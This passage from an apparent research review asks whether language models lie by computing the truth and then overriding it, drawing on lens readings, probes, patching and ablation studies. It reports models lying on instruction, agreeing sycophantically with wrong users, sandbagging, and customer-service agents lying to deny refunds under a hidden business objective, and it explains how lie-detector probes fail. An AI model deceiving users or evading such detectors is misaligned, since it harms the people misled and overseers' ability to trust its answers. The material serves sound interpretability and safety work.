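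But by the time the user asks "Are you sure?", the model has already written the correct answer in the conversation, so the heads could be taking it from that text. Suppressing a written answer is easier than suppressing one that the model has only worked out internally, and the experiment does not show that the latter ever happens.

An instruction to lie usually comes before any answer, as a stated opinion can, but like "Are you sure?", it doesn't specify a replacement answer. Neither result therefore settles how a model lies on request.

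### Lies that take shape before the reply

The main evidence that a model instructed to lie directly builds the false answer comes from Huan and colleagues, who traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the template tokens. In the Australia run, possible lies appeared in the middle and late layers at these tokens, before the model began its reply. The last layer then replaced each one with the next piece of the template.

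Candidate answers also appear at this stage in honest runs, so they aren't specific to lying. The interventions are stronger evidence. Across 200 examples, Huan and colleagues switched off the blocks that process each token separately, only at the template tokens and five layers at a time. Between layers 1 and 15, this badly damaged the model's ability to lie, and it often told the truth instead. Neither this nor switching off attention there had much effect on honest answers.

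They then cut individual connections to find where the template tokens got their information. These tokens draw on the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and on the words that call for a lie at around layers 11 and 12. The final token collects the result at around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar arrangement in somewhat later layers. On this account, the template tokens combine the fact and the instruction to produce a lie. This looks like redirected retrieval on an open question, where the model has no options to choose from and no user suggests a city.

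But "Canberra" leads before any of these wrong cities, in the late layers at the question mark, just before the template begins. It leads there even though the instruction to lie came earlier in the prompt and the model could already use it. So the Australia run does go from truth to lie, but across tokens rather than up through the layers of one token.

As far as these results go, the visible "Canberra" appears too late to be what the model reverses when it lies. An attention head in layer 10 can read only what earlier tokens held after layer 9. An answer that becomes readable at the question mark only late in the network therefore cannot reach the template tokens at layers 10 to 13, where Huan and colleagues find the decisive connections. "Canberra" may simply be the honest answer the model would have given if the prompt had stopped at the question mark. This argument would fail if an earlier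 layer already held the fact at the question mark in a form that the lens cannot read. Chen and colleagues' opinion signal shows that such forms exist.

The finding that ablating 12 heads cuts lying to the rate of ordinary error fits both views equally well. Ablation would allow the true answer through whether the heads reverse it after it forms or steer the search away from it. The longer answers do not settle the question either. Asked for made-up facts about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it described the founder of Amazon. The ablated model could have recovered a suppressed fact or just failed to process the request for a lie.

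### How the first view can reply

A defender of reversal can point out that sycophancy is a poor guide to lying on request, because a user who names an option gives the model a specific answer to adopt and an instruction to lie does not. Two patching results suggest that this difference is real. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models of eight or nine billion parameters medical exam questions with a wrong hint from a source such as a board-certified physician. When they took the change that the hint made to the model's state on one question and added it to the hint-free run of the same question, they reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the wrong answers. The average of those changes over all questions did no better than a random vector. This is expected if each change points to a particular option, since averaging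 mixes pointers to different options. For instructed lying on true/false statements, Yang and colleagues found that an average over many lying runs was enough to produce most of the shift, so the general signal to lie that a reversal needs seems to exist there.

The order of the prompt may also matter, because tokens can draw only on what comes before them. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Sun and colleagues put the persuasive passage before the options, so in both studies the model's processing of the options could already reflect the wrong answer. Joswin and colleagues put the hint last, where it cannot affect how the model processes the question and options. They trained probes for the correct letter on runs without hints and applied them to runs with hints. On questions where Gemma-2-9B followed the physician's wrong hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above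 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, well below the 0.25 expected by chance. The model's internal state had therefore come to mark the hinted letter the way it would normally mark the correct one.

Joswin and colleagues call this the erasure of the correct answer. That is too strong, because they did not train probes on the hinted runs themselves, and Mallen and colleagues recovered the truth from the final layer of deceptive models by training probes on the deceptive runs. The result is still truth-then-override, since a correct answer is readable before it gives way to a false one, and it occurred without anyone telling the model to lie. This early correct answer is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, the answer reaches the final token only at layer 28. Perhaps the correct letter leads for a layer or two before the hinted one takes over. Joswin and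 colleagues also found that the reasoning models write out can show the same pattern. In one case Gemma correctly worked out which lab values to expect, as it had without the hint, and then picked the physician's option, which contradicted them.

Another objection is that Wang and colleagues' decision score tracks only the answer letters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two steps, in which the model first selects the content of an answer and then finds the matching letter. A model might have settled on helium and dropped it before any letter was involved, and their curves would not show the change. Chen and colleagues' patching has the same limit because they changed only the final token, while the tokens of the options themselves could encode the model's judgment of which one is right.

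*Semantic Gravity Wells* gives the clearest case of an instruction lowering an answer's probability after it has risen. Its prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B for one word, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious one. When the model obeyed, the forbidden word's probability still rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising. On prompts where the model would otherwise almost certainly have used the word, its final probability averaged 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the ban. The prompt offers no replacement word, so this test is closer to an instruction to lie than sycophancy is. However, the ban names the word, which can make it more likely, and a model can avoid "Paris" without saying anything false.

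Pandey claims that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway. This is weaker support for the override view than it may seem, because a model can register that hydrogen is wrong without ever favouring helium. Chen and colleagues add that Pandey found the shared heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably track whether a claim is true rather than what the user thinks.

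The defender could also ask whether these findings hold for other models, since much of the evidence for redirected retrieval comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that this model has separate internal signals for giving way on facts and on matters of opinion, while in Gemma-3-12B the two signals are nearly the same.

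### An experiment on instructed lying

Sycophancy looks like redirected retrieval when the user names an answer before the question, and more like an override when the user only expresses doubt or when the hint comes last. For instructed lying, existing experiments do not show which view is right. Finding the instruction in an early layer would not settle the question, because that is consistent with both views. In the closest existing work, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied models that answer badly on purpose, some of them only because the prompt tells them to. It found that early layers record the intent before a later layer settles on an answer, but the later layer could be either choosing a wrong answer or replacing a right one.

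Finding the correct answer ranked above the others is also not enough, because the experiment has to show that the lie depends on it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against attributing a later report to an earlier commitment, and "Canberra" at the question mark shows how easily that could happen.

Chen and colleagues' label swap could be adapted to do that. Suppose a model told to lie answers B to a four-option question whose correct answer is D. A researcher would write a second prompt with the same instruction to lie but with the two labels swapped, so that B is correct. The researcher would then copy the states at the template tokens and the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Because both runs contain the instruction, the copied states differ only in which label is correct.

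If lying is a reversal, the copied state should favour B in some middle layers, because B is the right answer in the run it came from. The remaining layers would then turn the model away from B, so copying in a state that favours B would make B less likely. That result would be hard to explain in any other way. If the instruction redirects the search, no layer should behave like that. A state copied from before the false answer forms would contain no answer, and the model would go on answering B. A state copied from the layer where the false answer forms, or from any later layer, would bring in the second run's lie.

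The researchers would have to leave out questions where the model lies by always choosing the same letter. They would also have to count the results question by question, since an average could hide a mixture of the two patterns. Because the correct answer may be encoded in a form the lens can't read, they would also need probes to check which answer each copied state favours.

Open questions have no labels to swap, but they allow a simpler test. Huan and colleagues cut the template tokens off from "Australia" and from the words that ask for a lie. Cutting them off from the question mark, where "Canberra" appears, would show whether the model needs that answer to lie. If it still says "Melbourne", the correct answer at the question mark was a by-product that the lie did not depend on.

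## The view that the pattern says little about lying

Both views assume that a model's layers reveal the order in which it considers its answers, and that this order is related to lying. A sceptic can reject either assumption. The tools used to read the layers may get the order wrong. A model may also switch from one answer to another whenever a task calls for something other than its usual reply, whether or not the reply deceives anyone.

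### Answers the logit lens cannot see

A logit-lens reading is meaningful only if the middle layer already stores "Sydney" along the direction that stands for "Sydney" at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the evidence against this assumption. The statistical structure of the residual stream drifts across layers, and the lens is biased towards some tokens, unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. If a lying model holds its false answer in another format for a few layers, the lens will show the true answer ahead at first and the false one overtaking it later, even though the false answer was present throughout.

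For example, suppose a state consists of three numbers, and the output matrix reads the score of "Canberra" from the first and the score of "Sydney" from the second. A middle layer holds (2, 0, 5), where the third number is how that layer records "Sydney". A later layer adds the third number to the second. At the middle layer, the lens gives "Canberra" a score of 2 and "Sydney" a score of 0, so "Canberra" looks seven times as probable as "Sydney". At the output the scores are 2 and 5, so "Sydney" is twenty times as probable as "Canberra". The later layer only changed the format in which "Sydney" was recorded and did not override anything.

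Chen and colleagues used patching to find an opinion signal several layers before the lens showed anything, so the signal was in a format the lens cannot read. The opposite error is also possible, because a real override would look like redirected retrieval if the correct answer were in such a format.

The tuned lens is a partial remedy. It learns a translation for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

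$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U (A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\right)$$

Researchers train the translation to make each layer's reading match the model's final output. This rewards predicting that output well, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide the intermediate steps. The translation skips those steps even more than the logit lens does. If the training text is mostly truthful, the translation might also learn that internal states about Australia's capital tend to lead to "Canberra", and show "Canberra" before the model has retrieved it.

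A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads a state by its effect on later output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, introduced it. For each layer, the researchers estimated how a small change in the residual stream alters the final layer's state, at that token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_l$:

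$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the invented example, $J_l$ would carry the third number into the second, and "Sydney" would lead in the middle layer too. According to Barez and colleagues, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, it is informative only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. Because it averages over ordinary text, it could also miss a format that a model uses only when it lies.

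Researchers partly answer this objection by applying the same lens to honest and lying runs of the same question. A bias towards certain tokens should affect both runs about equally, so a gap between them at layer 16 reflects a real difference in the states. But the comparison doesn't establish when the false answer formed, since the lying run may have held it for several layers before the lens could show it. Patching is a better defence of the layer readings because it doesn't depend on the output's format. The objection therefore most weakens claims that rest on the lens alone, such as the reading of "Canberra" at the question mark.

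### What a probe's label can hide

A linear probe learns whatever direction separates its examples, so a layer's format matters less. But the model may not use the information a probe finds, and a probe can score well by fitting accidents in its training data. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scores 90 percent on true and false labels and 85 percent on random ones has found very little.

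Truth may not have a single direction either. Long and colleagues used a model of the internal state from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024):

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state for a topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose sign flips when the statement is negated. True and false statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$ when affirmed and along $t_G - t_P$ when negated.

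If $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2), those directions are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A probe that has learned the first gives a true negated statement a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and classifies it as false. The word "not" has reversed the probe without anyone lying. An instruction to lie also changes the wording of the prompt, so a reversed probe, such as the one Campbell and colleagues found after layer 23 of Llama-2-70B-chat, isn't enough to show that the model has reversed a judgement. Under deceptive prompts, Long and colleagues' ordinary probe reached 69 percent accuracy at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the probe built on this formula, which allows for negation, reached 80 percent.

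The conclusion drawn from a probe can depend heavily on its labels, as in Long and colleagues' main argument. They trained each probe to predict the word its prompt called for. Accuracy was close to chance at layer 8 and reached 80 percent or more at layer 15 under all three prompts. From this they concluded that the model's "factual signal is preserved" and that later layers promote the opposite word, though they said probes could not prove this causally.

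The conclusion holds only if the probe in the deceptive runs is detecting the fact. But the label in those runs was always the reverse of the truth, so the probe could be detecting the planned lie instead. Campbell and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing probes trained on honest runs on lying runs. If $y$ is the required word and $\tau$ is the statement's truth value, both coded +1 for "True", then $y = \tau$ under the truthful prompt and $y = -\tau$ under the deceptive one. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, a probe that predicts $y$ in the deceptive runs with weights $w$ and constant $b$ predicts $\tau$ exactly as well with $-w$ and $-b$. Long and colleagues would therefore have found the same 80 percent whether the layer recorded only the fact or only the planned lie.

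Asking the question in two ways would separate these possibilities. Half the prompts could ask whether a statement is true and half whether it is false, with the model answering yes or no. If the statement is true, a lying model answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Across the lying runs, whether the statement is true would then be independent of the word the model is about to say, so a probe for one would no longer detect the other.

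Another result from Long and colleagues fits poorly with a late reversal. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a layer's state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary (about 128,000 per layer for Llama). They averaged each feature's activity over all the statements for each kind of prompt, then compared the averages. The truthful and neutral averages were nearly the same throughout the network, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply at around layers 10 to 15, where probe accuracy under the deceptive prompt also rose from 59 to 80 percent. The instruction had therefore changed the state by the time the probe could read the answer, so the model is unlikely to have first formed a complete answer that the instruction had not affected.

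However, this doesn't show that the truth signal changes sign. Imagine a feature that is active on true statements in honest runs and on false statements in lying runs. If half the statements are true, its average is the same in both, so even a perfect reversal wouldn't show up in the comparison. The simplest explanation for the change at layers 10 to 15 is that the model is representing the instruction itself. The same goes for a feature at layer 16 that was active almost only under truthful prompts. Long and colleagues suggest that mid-layer features like it suppress the truth, but it might just indicate that the prompt asked for honesty.

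There is better evidence that models use the information that probes find. One test is to delete the probe's direction $w$ from the state and see whether the answers change:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Campbell and colleagues ran a more thorough version on Llama-2-70B-chat. They took five layers at a time and, over the last 15 tokens, removed everything a linear classifier could use to tell true statements from false ones. For most groups of layers, this barely changed the model's accuracy. It had the largest effect at layers 19 to 23, where patching also worked, and at layers 25 to 29. So the model uses something in those layers that varies with the truth, but this may be the answer it plans to give, which always matches the truth in honest runs and always opposes it in successful lies.

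### Off-by-one addition

Even if the tools are right and lying models do settle on the correct answer before replacing it, a sceptic can question whether this pattern is specific to lying. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a similar switch in arithmetic. Their prompts contained sums whose answers were always one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum such as 3+3. With 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B gave an answer that was one too high 86 percent of the time.

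The logit lens suggests that the model first computes the ordinary sum. Its readings for normal and off-by-one prompts diverged after layer 25 of 42, and in the off-by-one runs they favored the ordinary sum much less after layer 38. Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to six attention heads between layers 25 and 39. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, and its off-by-one accuracy fell from 86 percent to 0. Replacing six random heads made almost no difference. Each head supplies part of the operation. For instance, one raises the score of the next number up, and another raises the scores of all digits above the ordinary answer.

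These heads also contribute to other tasks that end with an adjustment to the answer, including a multiple-choice test in which the model had to move each answer forward one letter (a correct B became C), a simple cipher, and addition in base 8. In the cipher, the adjusted answer is correct and misleads nobody. Even "3+3=7" counts as a lie under the working definition if the model answers 6 when asked to be truthful. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to identify a lie.

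Ye and colleagues likewise say that, given Halawi and colleagues' mislabeled examples, the model first classifies the item and then applies a rule that swaps the labels. This adds to the doubt about whether that experiment involved lying at all. If it didn't, switching off the responsible heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

The sceptic's case is weaker for instructed lying, which seems to depend on different heads. Ye and colleagues found that the heads that add one in Llama-3-8B are in layers 23 to 26 of 32. The heads that Yang and colleagues used to turn honest answers into lies were mostly in layers 13 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model that also has 32 layers. The comparison is indirect because off-by-one addition relies on examples, while lying relies on an instruction. A researcher could test directly whether lying depends on the off-by-one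 heads by switching them off while the model lies on request. If it lies as well as before, the two tasks follow a similar pattern but don't use the same mechanism.

### When the wrong answer is already in the text

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports what sounds like an override in a setting without deception. The experiment used 300 questions and four models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. One prompt described a medical emergency in the United States and ended with "Dial:". Marín then added either the correct number, 911, or the British one, 999, and used a logit lens at that last token to measure the correct token's share of the probability given to the pair.

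The share rose from 0.5 to between 0.77 and 0.90 when the correct token was in place. It fell to 0.08 in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B when the token was wrong. Marín concludes that these models retrieve the correct answer and then actively suppress it.

The readings do not establish that sequence. An override would require the correct token to lead at some layer before the wrong one overtook it, and Marín reports no such phase for the wrong answers. The two results are also close to mirror images, which suggests that the state simply favours whichever token the model has just read. Marín notes this and compares it to confirmation bias. The experimenter also wrote the wrong answer, so the model never chose it.

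Marín also found that right and wrong continuations push the internal state in different directions but by almost the same distance. The states for the two continuations also moved apart, though by less, in questions where no fact favoured either token, so we can't infer anything about truth from a change of direction without a comparison. This separation is not the rotation of the truth axis seen in lying studies, so the resemblance is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

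### Separating lying from swapping labels

A model told to lie on a true/false question has to try to mislead someone and also output the opposite of its usual word. To see which of these produces the internal pattern, researchers need a task that reverses the word without misleading anyone.

Campbell and colleagues came close to such a control by accident. They list one of the ten prompts in their study as a lying prompt, but it asks for no deception. It tells the model to complete the task competently and to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true. Llama-2-70B-chat mostly failed to reverse its answers, which were still correct 46 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the topic and the scripted opening of its reply. Under a prompt that called it a lying and deceitful AI, it was correct only 2 to 23 percent of the time.

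On one interpretation, this counts against the sceptic, because if lying were just swapping two words, a model that can lie should be able to swap them. Perhaps the model learned a routine for lying from human text, which contains many lies, but has no such routine for an arbitrary code. However, the prompts were poorly matched. The scripted openings included "The statement is definitely", which invites a plain judgement more than a coded one. And because the model rarely swapped the words, its internal states under the swapping prompt cannot show what swapping looks like.

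A proper control would use a model that can do both, and would cross the two factors. For a true statement, the correct outputs would be:

| Instruction | Usual labels | Swapped labels, known to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | "True" | "False" |
| Lie | "False" | "True" |

Swapping the labels, so that "True" means false, can help separate lying from reversing the output word, because the model then lies about a true statement by saying "True". If the heads that matter for lying are there to reverse the output word, they should be active for honest answers with swapped labels and for lies with the usual ones. If they serve deception, they should be active for lies with either set of labels. The test would need an honest prompt and a lying prompt for each set of labels, all similar in length and wording. Researchers should keep only statements on which the model follows all four prompts.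 They could also patch states from an honest run with swapped labels into a lying run to see whether one kind of reversal can replace the other.

Yang and colleagues found a rotation like the one in lying models when a model only had to describe a table from the other side. At least part of the pattern therefore seems to come from taking a different standpoint.

### Whether a truth signal is a belief

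People who describe a model as overriding the truth often imply that it believed the truth. Whether that description is apt depends on what an internal state must do to count as a belief. The working definition of a lie does not include belief.

If a belief is a state that plays a certain role, there is a reasonable case for calling some truth signals beliefs. Long and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements, also worked to some degree on compound sentences and on claims about other subjects. Erasing the signal in the layers that Campbell and colleagues identified changed the model's answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds that models have a small set of internal representations they can report when asked and use in reasoning. When these are suppressed, a model still writes fluently but struggles with harder inferences. When a model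 plays a character, these representations also mark its replies as fictional, so it can distinguish what it says from what it would say in its own voice. A truth signal that behaved like this would play much of the role that beliefs play.

However, probes learn from statements about well-known facts that people have labeled true or false. Among these, the true statements are nearly always the often-repeated ones, so a probe could be detecting either truth or repetition. The signal is also less consistent than a belief should be. When Long and colleagues plotted the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the two directions in which the states varied most, true and false statements about cities formed separate clusters. True and false statements from a more varied collection of common claims did not, although such plots can miss a signal in other directions.

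A model's mistakes would be a better test of whether a signal tracks belief than facts it gets right. If a model consistently names the wrong capital for some country, its belief is the wrong answer. A signal that tracks belief should mark that answer as true, even when the model is told to lie and names a different city.

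## Whether the pattern holds in larger models and in lies nobody asked for

If a model lies by working out the truth and then reversing it, the reversal is an extra step that some models may never have learned. The smallest chat models may be among these.

The researchers who described three stages of lying in Llama-2-7B-chat also gave their lying prompt to Qwen-1.8B-chat, an Alibaba model with 1.8 billion parameters. It never lied. Its internal states went through the first two stages, separating the lying prompt from the honest one and then true statements from false ones. But the axis separating true from false statements stayed almost parallel under the two prompts through the last layer. Qwen-14B-chat lied most of the time, and its axis under the lying prompt turned only partway. In Llama-3-70B, Yi-1.5-34B and Gemma-2-27B, which can all lie on request, the two axes ended up pointing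 in opposite directions.

This match between rotation and lying is less informative than it looks, because the researchers compared the models at the final layer. There, the axes may just track the next word. That word is the same under both prompts if the model stays truthful and the opposite if it lies, whether or not the model ever favoured the true answer. It would be more informative if the angle in the middle layers predicted which models can lie.

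The researchers tried only one wording, so Qwen-1.8B may also be able to lie under another prompt. Campbell and colleagues found that prompts that worked on Llama-2-70B-chat tended to work poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. This is partly a scoring problem. When told to lie, Llama-2-7B-chat often put "wink wink" or "giggles" before its answer, so a test that checks only the first token misses it. Even the 70-billion-parameter model tended to put filler words before "True" more often than before "False". First-token scores therefore understate how well some models lie, though this doesn't explain Qwen-1.8B's truthful answers.

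*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the angle between a model's truth direction with and without added context. The angle began to shrink at around layer 9 in the Llama and Mistral models, but only at layers 14 to 16 in the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models. If small models identify what is true at later layers, they also have fewer layers left in which to override it. One guess is that this is why some of them fail to lie.

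### Pandey's comparison of three model sizes

Pandey ran the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B while users told them what they believed the answer to a trivia question was. Each model saw 200 pairs of prompts, one with a correct opinion and one with a mistaken one. Pandey separated the trials in which the model agreed with a mistaken user from those in which it resisted. The score at each layer is the log-odds of the answer token over its opposite, which is the difference between their logits. For Pandey's argument to work, a positive score has to mean that the layer leans towards rejecting the user's mistake. The measure, called DIFF, is the gap between the average scores of the two groups:

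$$\mathrm{DIFF}(l) = \bar{s}_{\text{resist}}(l) - \bar{s}_{\text{agree}}(l)$$

The peak excess is how far the largest gap (DIFF) exceeds the gap at the last layer, as a percentage of the last-layer gap. In Gemma-2-2B, DIFF peaked at 20.12 at layer 19 and fell to 8.87 at the last layer, so the peak excess is (20.12 − 8.87) / 8.87 = 1.27, or 127 percent.

| Model | Layers | Largest DIFF | Layer of largest DIFF | DIFF at last layer | Peak excess |
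|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets a peak followed by a fall as a sign that the model's state moves towards the correct answer before the last layers produce agreement. On this account, small models have a distinct override, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the override consists of many small contributions.

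The measure cannot support that inference, because the peak excess can be 0 percent whether or not the model first favours the truth. Suppose a resisting trial scores 0, +2, +3 and +4 at four successive depths. If an agreeing trial scores 0, +2, −1 and −3, it favours the truth and then overrides it. DIFF is 0, 0, 4 and 7, so it peaks at the last layer and the peak excess is 0 percent, the same as in Llama-3.1-70B. If the agreeing trial instead scores 0, −0.5, −2 and −3, it never favours the truth, but DIFF is 0, 2.5, 5 and 7 and the peak excess is again 0 percent.

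A gap that peaks in the middle layers is just as ambiguous. Suppose the resisting trials average +22 in the middle layers and +5 at the output, while the agreeing trials average +2 and then −4. The gap falls from 20 to 9, and the agreeing trials favoured the truth for a while. But middle averages of +14 and −6 would give the same gaps, and then the agreeing trials would never have favoured the truth. The peak shows only that the two groups already differed by the middle layers, which, if anything, counts against a late override.

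Pandey shuffled the labels "agreed" and "resisted" 1,000 times and found that the gaps between the groups were larger than chance would produce at 15 of 27 readings in Gemma-2-2B, 25 of 33 in Mistral-7B and 25 of 81 in Llama-3.1-70B. This test shows that the groups differ, but not which of them moved. The groups also contain different questions, and a model probably resists most often on the questions it knows best. Plotting the agreeing trials on their own, and counting the questions on which they ever scored above zero, would show more directly what happens when the model agrees. Wang and colleagues plotted the options separately in two models of seven to eight billion parameters and found no layer with a strong preference for the correct answer once a user had named a wrong one.

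The evidence for a trend with size is also weak. It comes from one model of each size, each from a different company, and the Mistral-7B peak is only two layers before the end.

### Redundancy in larger models

The flat curve in Llama-3.1-70B and the flip that Campbell and colleagues found at layers 19 to 23 of Llama-2-70B-chat could both be accurate results, though they seem to conflict. Campbell and colleagues studied instructed lying with probes, while Pandey studied sycophancy with the logit lens, which can miss information that is not yet in the format of the output words. The layers before 40 in Llama-2-70B-chat contribute almost nothing directly to "True" or "False", so a flip at layers 19 to 23 would barely show on a logit-lens curve. Running both tools on the same model and task would show whether the results conflict.

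Pandey explains the results in the 70-billion-parameter model as redundancy, with other components making up for any that a researcher switches off. Pandey found that 57 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B are shared between sycophancy and judging statements. Copying their output from runs with a correct user into runs with a mistaken one closed 13.1 percent of the gap between the runs, against 0.7 percent for random heads. Replacing their output with its average had no such effect. In Mistral-7B both tests worked, at 19.4 and 12.9 percent respectively. The 70B results are what one would expect if the heads had backups, since the heads can shift the answer but the model can do without them. However, 13 percent also leaves most of the gap to other components.

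A test on Qwen2.5-72B gave similar results. Pandey switched off, one at a time, 16 of the blocks that process each token separately. Fourteen of them changed what the shared heads wrote. Three late blocks, at layers 62, 74 and 78, shifted the balance between agreeing and disagreeing by 2.2 to 4.7 logits while changing the heads' output only modestly, and the block at layer 70 shifted it 1.7 logits the other way. Many parts of the network evidently contribute, some in opposite directions.

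Still, redundancy does not imply that the answer changes gradually. If all the backups sat in the same few layers, a large model could withstand the loss of any of them and still switch answers abruptly. The spread across heads also does not grow steadily with model size. Pandey switched off every attention head, then restored the shared ones in order of importance until at least 80 percent of the usual sycophancy returned. This took two heads in Gemma-2-2B and eight in Gemma-2-27B, but only one in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

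*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) has the widest comparison of sizes, covering 31 open-weight models of two billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under prompts that gave them various reasons to lie, such as pressure, a role to play or a plain instruction. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute, then tested four lie detectors, two of them probes on the model's internal states. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The difference between lying and honest runs therefore does not seem to fade in larger models. But each probe reads a single layer, so the result doesn't show whether the truth appeared inside the model before the falsehood.

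A small pilot in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did examine order, and its results run against Pandey's trend. The pilot applied the Jacobian lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model read a customer's record, a question about whether the customer was eligible for something, and an instruction either to answer honestly or to deny eligibility. At the question, the lens showed "yes" leading "no" by about the same amount under both instructions. At the first token of the reply, the lead was smaller under the instruction to deny. In Qwen3.5-27B, the reading at the question also distinguished eligible customers from ineligible ones, and it dropped sharply by the time of the false reply. The distinction at the question was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B.

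The truth-then-override pattern is therefore clearer in the larger model, though it appears across tokens rather than across the layers of one token. The pilot covered only 16 scenarios, and the researchers warn that the readings do not establish belief or causation. Like "Canberra" at the question mark, the early "yes" may be a by-product that the model did not need in order to lie.

### Lies in pursuit of a goal

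That study is mainly about lying without an instruction. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, casts a model as a customer-service agent. It first asks the model a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and keeps only the cases the model gets right. The model then talks to the customer under a private business objective that favours denying the refund but never mentions lying. Across 18 models, the agents lied in about a quarter of cases, compared with 69 percent when the prompt told them to deceive. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied without an instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half the cases, and Llama-3.1-8B, which much of the layer-by-layer work depends on, did so in about half. The pilot with the Jacobian lens used only explicit instructions to deny, so it does not cover these lies.

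Most research on model internals during strategic deception, meaning deception in pursuit of a goal, uses probes to detect it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known of these probes in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, the method pairs factual statements with a system prompt that encourages either honesty or deception, then trains a linear probe on the internal states at a few tokens of each statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2 percent.

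Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of truth-then-override. The training examples differ mainly in the prompt, so the probe can learn to recognise a model that has been told to deceive without learning which answer is correct. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this kind of mistake. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience will mark the wrong answer as true. Other tests made the false answer the more likely text, or gave it to a character who believed it. Each probe failed at least one test.

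The same researchers studied falsehoods that nobody directly requests. They told Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to play characters such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy, without telling them how to answer any question. The models answered in character, contradicting what they said as ordinary assistants, and under the working definition those answers are lies. Many of the earlier probes could not tell true answers from false ones when both appeared under the same character's prompt. A new probe, trained partly on correct answers that broke an instruction, separated them better than any of the others. So even in a model with 70 billion parameters, a probe can detect what the model would say as an ordinary assistant while it plays a character. Since the probe reads only one layer, it cannot show whether the model ever favored that answer over the one it gave.

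Probes for truth also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five sorts of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one sort generally worked on the others, and worked to varying degrees on earlier tests of goal-directed deception, such as hiding insider trading. But on sycophantic lies they scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did no better in a test where the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest and the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0 on that test, and a probe for what the user expected close to 1, so the probes seem to have tracked neither.

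A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so the signal was there and the narrower probes had missed it. Pandey argues that narrow probes fit details of one task, and reports transfer scores of 0.83 to 0.85 from sycophancy to false statements in three models, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe's failure on a new kind of lie is weak evidence that the model does not represent the truth.

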